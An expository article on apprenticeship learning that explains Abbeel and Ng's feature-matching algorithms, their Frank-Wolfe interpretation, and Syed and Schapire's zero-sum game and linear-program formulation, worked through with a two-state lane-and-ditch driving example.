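# Apprenticeship Learning as a Game and as a Linear Program, and Its Relation to Adversarial Imitation Learning

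## Learning from an expert when the reward is unknown

In apprenticeship learning, a learner watches an expert to learn how to behave well in an environment, without an explicit statement of what counts as behaving well. It is a form of imitation learning, which covers learning behaviour from demonstrations in general, and it uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. A designer ordinarily supplies that reward, but here the learner, or apprentice, has only a list of the quantities on which the reward depends and some recordings of the expert's behaviour.

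*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known quantities and seeks a policy that performs about as well as the expert whatever the weights are. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) recasts the problem as a game between the apprentice and an opponent who picks the weights. A linear program for the same game followed in 2008. Adversarial imitation learning grew out of these formulations in 2016. It trains a policy against a neural network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

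### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

Abbeel and Ng's motivating case is highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays away from the kerb and further still from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function has to specify exactly how to weigh these goals against each other. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently write such a function for "driving well". They granted that the true reward may be easy to state in English (it might be the driver's happiness), but it is hard to express as a function of what a computer can observe. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

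Later evidence bears them out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from published research and compared how each would score two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nine reward functions permitted the comparison, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score. Even the most cautious of the nine would have approved a driver who crashed some 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the standards of real roads do not apply.)

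Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had each written a linear reward function, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), engineers still generally design driving rewards by intuition, combining terms for speed, lane tracking and collision avoidance. Some researchers now have a language model write the reward, but as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) points out, the result still reduces several terms to one number.

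Much of the work in this process goes into the weights, which apprenticeship learning does not require the designer to choose. The designer still has to choose the terms. Syed and Schapire argue that it is usually much easier to specify what the reward depends on than to specify the reward itself, but it is still not easy. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and they warn that a reward function does not account for anything its designer leaves out. If the true reward includes something that the listed terms cannot express, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state.

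### The formal problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state from the current state and action, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Apprenticeship learning starts from an MDP with R removed, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R.

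A stationary policy π assigns each action a probability that depends only on the current state. Its value V(π) is the expected total discounted reward the agent collects by following π.

The designer supplies k features instead of the reward function R. A feature is a known function of the state, or of the state and action, such as whether the car has just hit something. The features form a vector φ, and the true reward is assumed to be R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) for some weight vector w that the apprentice does not know. The reward class is the set of reward functions that the permitted weights can produce.

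The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of the features: μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]. Syed and Schapire call the name somewhat misleading, since the quantity is a running total and not an average. Because expectation is linear, the weights come out of the sum:

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w · μ(π).

A policy's k feature expectations are therefore all we need to know about it to compute its value under any given reward in the class. Two policies with equal feature expectations have the same value under every such reward, even if they choose different actions.

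A mixed policy draws one stationary policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. If it draws π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). Mixing therefore makes every weighted average of achievable feature expectations achievable too, although it gains nothing over the best stationary policy when the reward is known.

### A two-state driving example

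A small driving problem can illustrate all the methods. The car is either in Lane or in Ditch, it starts in Lane, and the discount factor is 1/2. In Lane, the driver can go slow, which keeps the car in Lane, or fast, which sends it to Ditch with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in Lane. In Ditch, the driver can recover, which returns the car to Lane at the next step, or stay there. The two features are speed, which is 1 when the car drives fast in Lane and 0 otherwise, and safety, which is 1 in Lane and 0 in Ditch. Their weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

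A driver who always goes slow never leaves Lane. The speed total is 0 and the safety total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

Let x be the safety total from Lane for a driver who always goes fast and always recovers. The current step contributes 1, and everything afterwards counts half. With probability 1/2 the car stays in Lane and the future is worth x. With probability 1/2 it goes into Ditch, where it earns nothing for one step and then returns to Lane, so the future is worth x/2. Hence x = 1 + ½(½x + ¼x), which gives x = 8/5. The speed total is also 8/5, because this driver goes fast on every step in Lane. If the driver goes fast but stays in the ditch, the future from Ditch is worth nothing, so x = 1 + ¼x and both totals are 4/3. In each case x is the expected discounted number of steps in Lane. The policy's occupancy measure gives the same count for every state-action pair.

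There are two experts. The dawdling expert drives fast and, once in the ditch, stays there. The half-fast expert chooses fast or slow with equal probability at each step in Lane, and always recovers from the ditch. It enters the ditch with probability 1/4 from each step in Lane, so its safety total x satisfies x = 1 + ½(¾x + ⅛x), which gives x = 16/9. Its speed total is half that, 8/9.

| Policy | In Lane | In Ditch | Speed total | Safety total |
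|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | slow | never there | 0 | 2 |
| Fast-and-recover | fast | recover | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| Fast-and-stay (dawdling expert) | fast | stay | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Half-fast expert | fast or slow, 1/2 each | recover | 8/9 | 16/9 |

The half-fast expert's policy is random but stationary. A mixed policy instead tosses the coin once, at the start, and then follows either slow or fast-and-recover for the whole episode. This gives different totals, (4/5, 9/5).

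### What the apprentice has to achieve

Write π_E for the expert's policy and μ_E for its feature expectations. The apprentice must find a policy π with

V(π) ≥ V(π_E) − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance and the true, unseen weights determine both values. One way to be sure of this is to satisfy w · μ(π) ≥ w · μ_E − ε for every w that the reward class allows. The expert need not be optimal: Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

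The inequality only limits how much worse the apprentice can do than the expert, so the apprentice may do better. It can easily beat the dawdling expert, because fast-and-recover is both faster and safer, and so better under any weights. No policy beats the half-fast expert under all weights, because a policy with more of one feature has less of the other.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes behavioural cloning as learning a direct mapping from states to actions, usually by standard supervised learning. The designer collects pairs of states and expert actions, then chooses a model and fits it to predict the action from the state (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). This requires no reward. The approach is simple and popular, but *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reported that early clones of skilled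 human operators, though they worked, were brittle. *Physical AI* (2026) attributes this brittleness to limited coverage. The training data include the states that the expert visited, and a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can take the robot to states outside them.

In the driving example, a perfect clone of the dawdling expert sits in the ditch. A clone trained on a few recordings in which the car happened to stay in Lane has no data on what to do in Ditch. The apprentice has an advantage in both cases because it knows the features and, in the basic version of the problem, the transition probabilities, so it can work out that recovering is better. This knowledge is an extra assumption that cloning does not need.

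The apprentice also does not have to discover the true reward. That is the task of inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They named degeneracy as a key issue, because many reward functions can explain the same policy. The simplest example, given in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. In the two-state example, suppose an observer sees a driver who always goes fast and always recovers. With weight p on speed and 1 − p on safety, that policy earns 8/5 whatever p is, while slow earns 2(1 − p). The driver's behaviour is therefore optimal for every p from 1/5 to 1, and observing the driver for longer does not narrow this range.

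This ambiguity is harmless for the apprentice because one policy is optimal across the whole range. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough for computing an optimal policy. Although their paper's title mentions inverse reinforcement learning, Abbeel and Ng claim only to find a policy that performs well, not to recover the true reward. Their algorithm produces reward estimates along the way, but its guarantee rests on feature expectations and would hold even if every estimate were wrong.

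### Estimating the expert's feature expectations

The apprentice does not know μ_E and has to estimate it from m recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states (and actions, where the features depend on them). For each trajectory it adds up the discounted features, and then it averages over the trajectories:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾).

The inner sum has infinitely many terms, but recordings are finite. Discounting keeps the error from truncating the sum small. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps adds at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to its total, so stopping at H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) omits at most ε. With a discount factor of 1/2 and ε = 0.01, eight steps are enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiments, the same accuracy requires 917 steps.

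Sampling error is the other source of inaccuracy. Suppose the apprentice watches the dawdling expert three times, and the car enters the ditch after one fast step in the first two trajectories and after two fast steps in the third. The totals for each feature are 1, 1 and 3/2, so the estimate is (7/6, 7/6), while the true value is (4/3, 4/3). No policy in this example has a safety total below 4/3, so no driver could produce this estimate. Abbeel and Ng allow for such estimates in the full version of their proofs. The number of trajectories needed to keep the error within bounds depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the accuracy required. In their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used only one two-minute demonstration per driving style, sampled ten times a second.

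### Zero-sum games and linear programs

A zero-sum game is a contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) uses the matrix form, in which one player picks a row of a table of numbers, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number where they meet. Either player may choose at random, and a probability distribution over a player's choices is called a mixed strategy. If the table has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), a row player who picks the first row with probability p expects 3p against the first column and 1 − p against the second. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/4, which guarantees the row player an expected payment of 3/4. The column player can likewise hold the expected payment to 3/4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two guarantees are always equal, and their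 common amount is called the value of the game.

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations or inequalities. The game above becomes the linear program of choosing p and u to maximise u, subject to 3p ≥ u, 1 − p ≥ u and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. Here u is the guaranteed payment, and each column of the table gives one of the constraints on u. Every matrix game can be converted to a linear program in this way. The column player's problem gives a second program, the dual of the first, and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from the fact that the two programs have the same optimal value.

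## Matching the expert's feature expectations

The apprentice does not know the weights, so Abbeel and Ng give it a target that does not depend on them: the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. Their reward class contains every weight vector whose entries, taken as absolute values, sum to at most 1. The weights may be positive or negative, and each feature lies between 0 and 1. For any w in this class and any policy π,

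|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂,

where ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector x. The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, according to which the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w is at most the sum of its absolute entries, and so at most 1. If the apprentice's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is therefore within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class, including the true one.

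This leaves the geometric problem of finding a policy, possibly a mixed one, whose feature expectations lie close to a given point. There are too many policies to check them all. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has 4 to the power 16,384 deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state. Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms instead build a short list of policies, and they find each new one by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward they construct for the purpose.

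### The max-margin algorithm

The first algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy π₀ and repeats three steps.

1. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t for each policy πⱼ on the list.
2. If t ≤ ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w · φ, work out its feature expectations and add it to the list.

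Step 1 is the "inverse reinforcement learning" of the paper's title, since it guesses a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The limit on the length of w makes this step a quadratic program rather than a linear one. The same calculation trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the two groups are the expert's single point and the points for the policies in the list.

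The apprentice can mix the policies on its list to reach any point in the convex hull of their feature expectations, the smallest convex region containing them. The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point of this region, and w points from that point towards μ_E. The feature expectations of the policy found in step 3 lie as far in that direction as any policy's can, so adding the policy extends the region towards μ_E.

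When the algorithm stops, for every weight vector in the class, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert, to within ε. The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm cannot identify which policy does this for the true reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer either examine the policies and pick an acceptable one, or solve a second quadratic program to find the point closest to μ_E in the convex hull of the policies' feature expectations. That point is a weighted average of the feature expectations, and its weights are the probabilities with which a mixed policy selects each policy.

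A mixture of k + 1 policies is enough for either purpose, however many rounds the algorithm has run. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. With two features, as in the Lane and Ditch example, the mixture needs at most three policies.

### The projection algorithm

The second algorithm replaces the convex hull with a single point, μ̄, and chooses its weights without solving a quadratic program. It starts with μ̄ = μ(π₀), and each round runs as follows.

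1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄, and let t be the length of w. If t ≤ ε, stop.
2. Compute an optimal policy π for the reward w · φ, and its feature expectations μ(π).
3. Draw the line through μ̄ and μ(π), and move μ̄ to the point on that line closest to μ_E.

The new point is μ̄ + λ(μ(π) − μ̄), where

λ = (μ(π) − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖₂².

The new point is the orthogonal projection of μ_E onto the line. If μ_E is achievable, λ lies between 0 and 1, so a mixed policy can reach the new point by following π with probability λ and the previous mixture otherwise.

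The distance to the expert shrinks in every round because step 2 chooses a policy π that is optimal for the constructed reward. The expert's policy earns w · μ_E under that reward, so π earns at least as much. Measured from μ̄ in the direction of w, μ(π) therefore lies at least as far as μ_E, though it may also lie off to one side. Let θ be the angle at μ̄ between the directions of μ_E and μ(π). The perpendicular from μ_E to the line through μ̄ and μ(π) has length t sin θ, so the distance falls from t to t sin θ.

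The angle cannot come too close to 90 degrees. Each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies' feature expectations are further apart than D = √k/(1 − γ). The point μ(π) is therefore at least t ahead and at most D to the side, which gives tan θ ≤ D/t and

new distance / old distance ≤ D/√(D² + t²) = √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²t²).

While t is still above ε, each round removes at least a fraction of roughly (1 − γ)²ε²/(2k) of the remaining distance. The distance starts at D or less, so the algorithm reaches ε within

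O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The max-margin version obeys the same bound, since the hull that it searches contains the line segment used here. Syed and Schapire's 2007 algorithm reduces the dependence on the number of features from k ln k to ln k.

The bound is a very loose guide to actual running time. With 64 features and an accuracy of 0.01, measured after rescaling each feature's total to lie between 0 and 1, the formula behind it allows more than eight million rounds, while Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 rounds.

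### Copying the dawdling expert

Suppose the apprentice knows the dawdling expert's totals, (4/3, 4/3), exactly and starts the projection algorithm from the slow policy.

| Round | μ̄ (speed, safety) | Distance to expert | Weights w | Optimal policy for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | 1.49 | (4/3, −2/3) | fast-and-recover |
| 2 | (24/17, 28/17) | 0.32 | (−4/51, −16/51) | fast-and-stay |
| 3 | (4/3, 4/3) | 0 | (0, 0) | stop |

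The slow policy has less speed and more safety than the expert, so the first weights reward speed and penalise safety. Driving fast in Lane then earns 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 per step, while time in Ditch earns nothing, and the optimal policy is to go fast and recover. The perpendicular from μ_E meets the line at λ = 15/17. The apprentice's mixture now follows fast-and-recover with probability 15/17 and the slow policy otherwise, with totals of about 1.41 for speed and 1.65 for safety.

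This mixture is faster and safer than the expert, so the apprentice could stop here with a better policy under any non-negative weights. But the algorithm measures only the distance to the expert's feature expectations, which is still 0.32. Closing that gap means lowering both totals, so both weights turn negative. Each step in Lane now has a negative reward, and each step in Ditch has zero reward. The optimal policy is therefore to drive fast, which is the quickest way into the ditch, and stay there. This is exactly the expert's policy, and λ = 1 removes all earlier policies from the mixture. The max-margin algorithm would go through the same rounds here and end with the same policy.

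The Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits the size of the difference between the two values, so the apprentice's value cannot be much lower or much higher than the expert's. Syed and Schapire write that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". They confirmed this in a driving simulator with a deliberately bad expert, who drove at the slowest speed and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The demonstration had 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second, and the policy learned by the projection algorithm had the same figures.

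The apprentice copies the expert because Abbeel and Ng's reward class contains −w whenever it contains a weight vector w. To do at least as well as the expert under both, the apprentice must do exactly as well under each, apart from the tolerance. The class includes rewards that penalize safety, under which staying in the ditch could be good driving, so an apprentice that recovered could do worse than the expert. We know that both features in the example are good, but neither algorithm can use that knowledge.

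A designer can escape the upper limit by inspecting the policies and picking one. The final list contains slow, fast-and-recover and fast-and-stay, and anyone who knows that ditches are bad would choose fast-and-recover. But this choice relies on a person's judgement, whereas the algorithm was supposed to work without a stated reward.

The run also shows why the weights are not evidence of what the expert wants. The last non-zero pair, (−4/51, −16/51), describes a driver who dislikes speed and dislikes safety even more. The dawdler's policy is optimal for that driver, but the true weights in this example are non-negative, and the dawdler is driving badly. The weights are search directions, and in the projection algorithm they depend on the policy from which the search started.

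### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent chose one of the four compass directions, but with a 30 per cent chance the move failed and it moved at random instead. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and used one feature per region, equal to 1 when the agent was inside it. Each region had a 10 per cent chance of having a reward of random size, and the expert followed an optimal policy. When the two algorithms were given the expert's exact feature expectations, they approached them at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster.

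A second experiment varied the number of recorded trajectories and compared apprenticeship learning with three methods of direct imitation. The simplest repeated the expert's action in each cell the expert had visited and moved at random in the others. The other two treated all cells in a region alike. One chose actions with the frequencies observed in that region, and the other always took the most common action there. These two did better than cell-by-cell copying when there were few trajectories, but they never reached the expert's level with any number of trajectories, because the best action varies within a region. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert with far fewer trajectories than any of the three, and it needed even fewer when the regions that carried rewards were specified in advance.

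The comparison favours the apprentice in several ways. It had an exact solver and the true transition probabilities, which the imitators did not use, and its features could express the true reward perfectly. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy on its list, which a real apprentice could not pick out without knowing the true reward. The result is still good evidence for their main point, that 64 weights describe the task much more compactly than an action for each of 16,384 cells.

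The second test was a highway simulator. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and the driver can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Because the car cannot brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features record its position across the road, and ten more record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and the researchers then selected a policy by inspection.

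The "nice" style avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drives beside the road and swerves back to hit them. "Middle lane" stays in the middle and ignores other traffic. The table lists the collision feature for each style, on a scale where 1 would mean a collision at every moment.

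| Style | Collisions, demonstration | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policy reproduced the style in every case. They could not measure the policy's value because the demonstrations had no stated reward. Some features matched less closely. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent.

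The weights in this experiment mostly make sense. The right-lane-nasty and middle-lane demonstrations have the same collision rate, 0.0600, but the weight on collisions is more than ten times larger for the nasty driver, who was aiming at the cars, than for the middle-lane driver, who was ignoring them. The researchers wanted two-sided copying here, since a method that improved on the nasty driver would have failed to learn the style, but such copying is a fault when the demonstrator's collisions are mistakes.

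### The projection algorithm as a Frank-Wolfe method

In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method for minimising a convex function over a convex region. At each step, the method replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the region that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way there. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identifies the projection algorithm as an instance of this method.

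The region is the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies, a many-sided solid called a polytope. In the two-state example it is the triangle with corners at slow, fast-and-recover and fast-and-stay. The function is h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖₂², half the squared distance to the expert. Its slope at μ̄ is μ̄ − μ_E, so minimising the linear approximation means finding the policy that maximises (μ_E − μ̄) · μ(π). This is step 2 of the projection algorithm, and step 3 is choosing the best point on the line to the new policy. Zahavy and colleagues remark that the name "projection algorithm" is somewhat ironic, because Frank-Wolfe methods are useful precisely when projecting onto the whole region directly would take too much computation.

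The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe then gives a bound of O(k/((1 − γ)²ε²)) rounds, without Abbeel and Ng's logarithmic factor. Zahavy and colleagues also update the mixed policy's probabilities in every round, so they don't need the quadratic program at the end.

When the apprentice only has an estimate of μ_E, that estimate may lie outside the triangle of achievable feature expectations. The three recordings of the dawdling expert described earlier gave such an estimate, (7/6, 7/6). Starting again from slow, the algorithm finds the same two policies as before, but in the second round λ comes to 1.42, which is not a valid probability for following fast-and-stay. Zahavy and colleagues therefore restrict λ to between 0 and 1. The apprentice then settles on fast-and-stay with probability 19/20 and slow with probability 1/20. This mixture gives the achievable point closest to the estimate,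 but it is still 0.22 away, so the algorithm would never stop if its stopping rule required a smaller distance. Abbeel and Ng's full proof deals with such cases by showing convergence to a small ball around the estimate that overlaps the achievable region.

Plain Frank-Wolfe slows down as it nears a solution on the boundary of a polytope. A policy that joined the mixture early and later proves useless loses its probability only gradually, as each new policy lowers the probabilities of all the old ones. Zahavy and colleagues propose adding "away steps", which Wolfe introduced in 1970. In each round, the algorithm compares the usual move towards a new policy with a move directly away from the worst policy in the current mixture, and takes whichever reduces the distance more steeply. If an away step brings a policy's probability to zero, the policy is removed from the mixture.

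With away steps, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, which optimisation researchers call linear convergence. The number of rounds needed to reach error ε grows with log(1/ε), instead of with 1/ε² as in the plain method's bound. Making the result ten times more accurate multiplies the plain method's bound by a hundred, but with away steps it adds only a fixed number of rounds.

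Plain Frank-Wolfe can also achieve a linear rate, for example when the solution lies strictly inside the region, but apprenticeship learning does not meet that condition. The feature expectations of an expert who is optimal for some reward lie on the boundary, and an estimate of them may fall outside the region. The away-step result requires a polytope and a function that curves upwards in every direction, but not too sharply, and both requirements hold here. The speed depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the polytope's facial distance, which is the smallest gap between any face and the hull of the corners not on that face. For the triangle in the driving example, this is its smallest height, about 0.32. For a large MDP, it could be so small that the linear rate is of little practical use, and Zahavy and colleagues left open how to bound it in terms of the MDP.

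In their experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and a small highway simulator, the version with away steps converged clearly faster. They computed policies by Q-learning, an approximate method that learns from simulated experience, and estimated feature expectations from simulated runs. The advantage grew as they used more computation to make the policies and estimates more accurate. The modified algorithm still converges to the point nearest to μ_E, so, like the original, it would copy the dawdling expert.

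All these versions solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. At the end of their 2004 paper, Abbeel and Ng suggested using a linear program instead. An MDP with a known reward can be solved as a linear program, and the variables in its dual are the rates at which a policy visits each state and takes each action. An apprentice could constrain those rates directly. They expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small MDPs and left the idea for future work.

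## Apprenticeship learning as a zero-sum game

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms imitate the slow expert even when it drives into the ditch, because their reward class includes rewards that penalize safety. Syed and Schapire exclude such rewards by having the designer define each feature so that more of it is never worse, and by requiring the unknown weights to be non-negative. A feature that counts collisions must therefore have a minus sign, and features may take any value from −1 to 1. The weights must also sum to 1, but this only fixes the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward doubles every policy's value and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

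The apprentice no longer has to match the expert's feature expectations, so it can look for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead:

v* = max_ψ min_w [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

Here ψ is a mixed policy that draws from the deterministic stationary policies, and w is any permitted weight vector. For each ψ, the inner minimum is the smallest difference between the value of ψ and the expert's value under any reward in the class. The outer maximum is over ψ, so the chosen policy makes this smallest difference as large as possible. If the true reward is in the class, the value of the chosen policy exceeds the expert's by at least v*.

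### The game and its matrix

The formula describes a zero-sum game between the apprentice, who chooses ψ, and an adversary, who chooses w to make the apprentice do as badly as possible relative to the expert. Both choices are probability distributions. A mixed policy assigns probabilities to deterministic policies, and non-negative weights that sum to 1 are formally probabilities over features. The game therefore has a matrix with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, whose entries are

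G(i, j) = μᵢ(πⱼ) − μᵢ(π_E).

This is the apprentice's margin over the expert on feature i when the apprentice follows policy πⱼ. The adversary picks the row, and the apprentice picks the column and receives the margin as its payoff.

Against any given ψ, the adversary can do no better than put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice's margin is smallest. The apprentice's task is therefore to make its smallest margin as large as possible. In the driving example, subtracting the dawdling expert's totals, (4/3, 4/3), from those of each policy gives this matrix:

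| Margin over the dawdling expert | Slow | Fast-and-recover | Fast-and-stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −4/3 | 4/15 | 0 |
| Safety | 2/3 | 4/15 | 0 |

Fast-and-recover beats the expert by 4/15 on both features, and therefore under any weights. No mixture can guarantee a larger margin, because no other policy has as high a speed total. Hence v* = 4/15, and the apprentice chooses fast-and-recover, which leaves the ditch.

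The half-fast expert's totals are (8/9, 16/9), which give a different game:

| Margin over the half-fast expert | Slow | Fast-and-recover | Fast-and-stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −8/9 | 32/45 | 4/9 |
| Safety | 2/9 | −8/45 | −4/9 |

Every column now has a negative entry, so the apprentice has to mix policies. If it follows fast-and-recover with probability q and slow otherwise, its speed margin is (72q − 40)/45, which rises with q, and its safety margin is (10 − 18q)/45, which falls. Both are zero at q = 5/9. Adding fast-and-stay to the mix cannot help, since fast-and-recover has more of both features.

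The adversary can prevent the apprentice from outperforming the expert by choosing the weights (1/5, 4/5). Under these weights, slow, fast-and-recover and the expert all earn 8/5, while fast-and-stay earns 4/3. The best mixture, 5/9 fast-and-recover and 4/9 slow, has exactly the same totals as the expert, so v* = 0 and the game has the same solution as feature matching in this case.

### Why the game value is never negative

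A negative v* would mean that the apprentice could not even guarantee to keep up with the expert. Syed and Schapire rule this out with von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the value of the game stays the same if the adversary moves first:

v* = min_w max_ψ [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

In this order the apprentice knows w before it chooses a policy, so it faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward. Every such MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy earns at least as much as the expert under w. The bracket is therefore at least zero for every w, so its minimum over w is also at least zero.

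The theorem is needed here because the expert may randomize its actions while the apprentice mixes only deterministic policies, so the expert's policy need not be one of the columns. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives a shorter proof that lets the apprentice choose any stationary policy, including the expert's own, whose margin over itself is zero.

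In the formula with the adversary moving first, the inner maximum for a fixed w is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible value. The game value v* is the smallest such shortfall over the reward class, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for at least one permitted reward. The half-fast expert is optimal for the weights (1/5, 4/5), so no apprentice could be certain of beating it. The dawdling expert falls at least 4/15 short under all permitted weights. Syed and colleagues call the addition of v* to the guarantee "a kind of insurance against bad experts".

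### Unknown and mistaken signs

The apprentice outperforms the dawdling expert only because speed and safety are both known to be good. A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. If a policy's margin on the feature is d, its margin on the negative is −d, and one of these is at most zero. The smallest margin is therefore never positive, and since v* is at least zero, v* = 0. The apprentice can achieve this value only with d = 0.

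Syed (2010) proves in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that the apprentice has to match the expert on every feature that appears with both signs. Adding the negatives of all the features and a feature that is always zero makes it possible to express every reward in Abbeel and Ng's class. The zero feature takes up the remaining weight when the absolute weights sum to less than 1. The apprentice then has to match all the expert's feature expectations, and it ends up in the ditch again.

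The apprentice can sometimes improve on the expert even when the designer knows only some of the signs. Suppose the designer of the driving example knows that safety is good but is unsure about speed. The apprentice must match the dawdling expert's speed total of 4/3, but its safety total may be higher. Following fast-and-recover with probability 5/6 and slow otherwise gives totals of (4/3, 5/3) and never leaves the car in the ditch. However, the max-min objective does not favor this mixture over fast-and-stay, because both have a smallest margin of zero. If the designer is unsure about safety instead, no improvement is possible, because the dawdling expert has the lowest safety total that any policy can have and only fast-and-stay matches it.

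Giving the apprentice the wrong sign for a feature's weight can do more harm than leaving the sign unknown. Suppose the true weights are −3/4 on speed and 1/4 on safety, but the designer has told the apprentice that speed is good. Fast-and-recover then earns −4/5, while the dawdling expert earns −2/3. The apprentice does worse than the expert because the true reward lies outside the class of rewards it was told to consider.

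### Rewards outside the class and the worst case

Even with the right signs, the features may not express the true reward exactly. Let ε_R be the largest error in any state under the best-fitting permitted weights. Discounted over time, this error changes the apprentice's value and the expert's by at most ε_R/(1 − γ) each, so the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε_R/(1 − γ). In the driving example this is 4ε_R, so some of the 4/15 lead over the dawdling expert remains if the error is smaller than 1/15 per state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of only 0.01 per state could weaken the guarantee by 2 units of value.

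No adversary sets the rewards in a real driving task, and preparing for one can reduce the reward the apprentice earns. If speed and safety matter equally, fast-and-recover earns 8/5, while the mixture that solves the game against the half-fast expert earns 4/3. But if only safety matters, which the apprentice cannot rule out, fast-and-recover earns 8/45 less than the expert.

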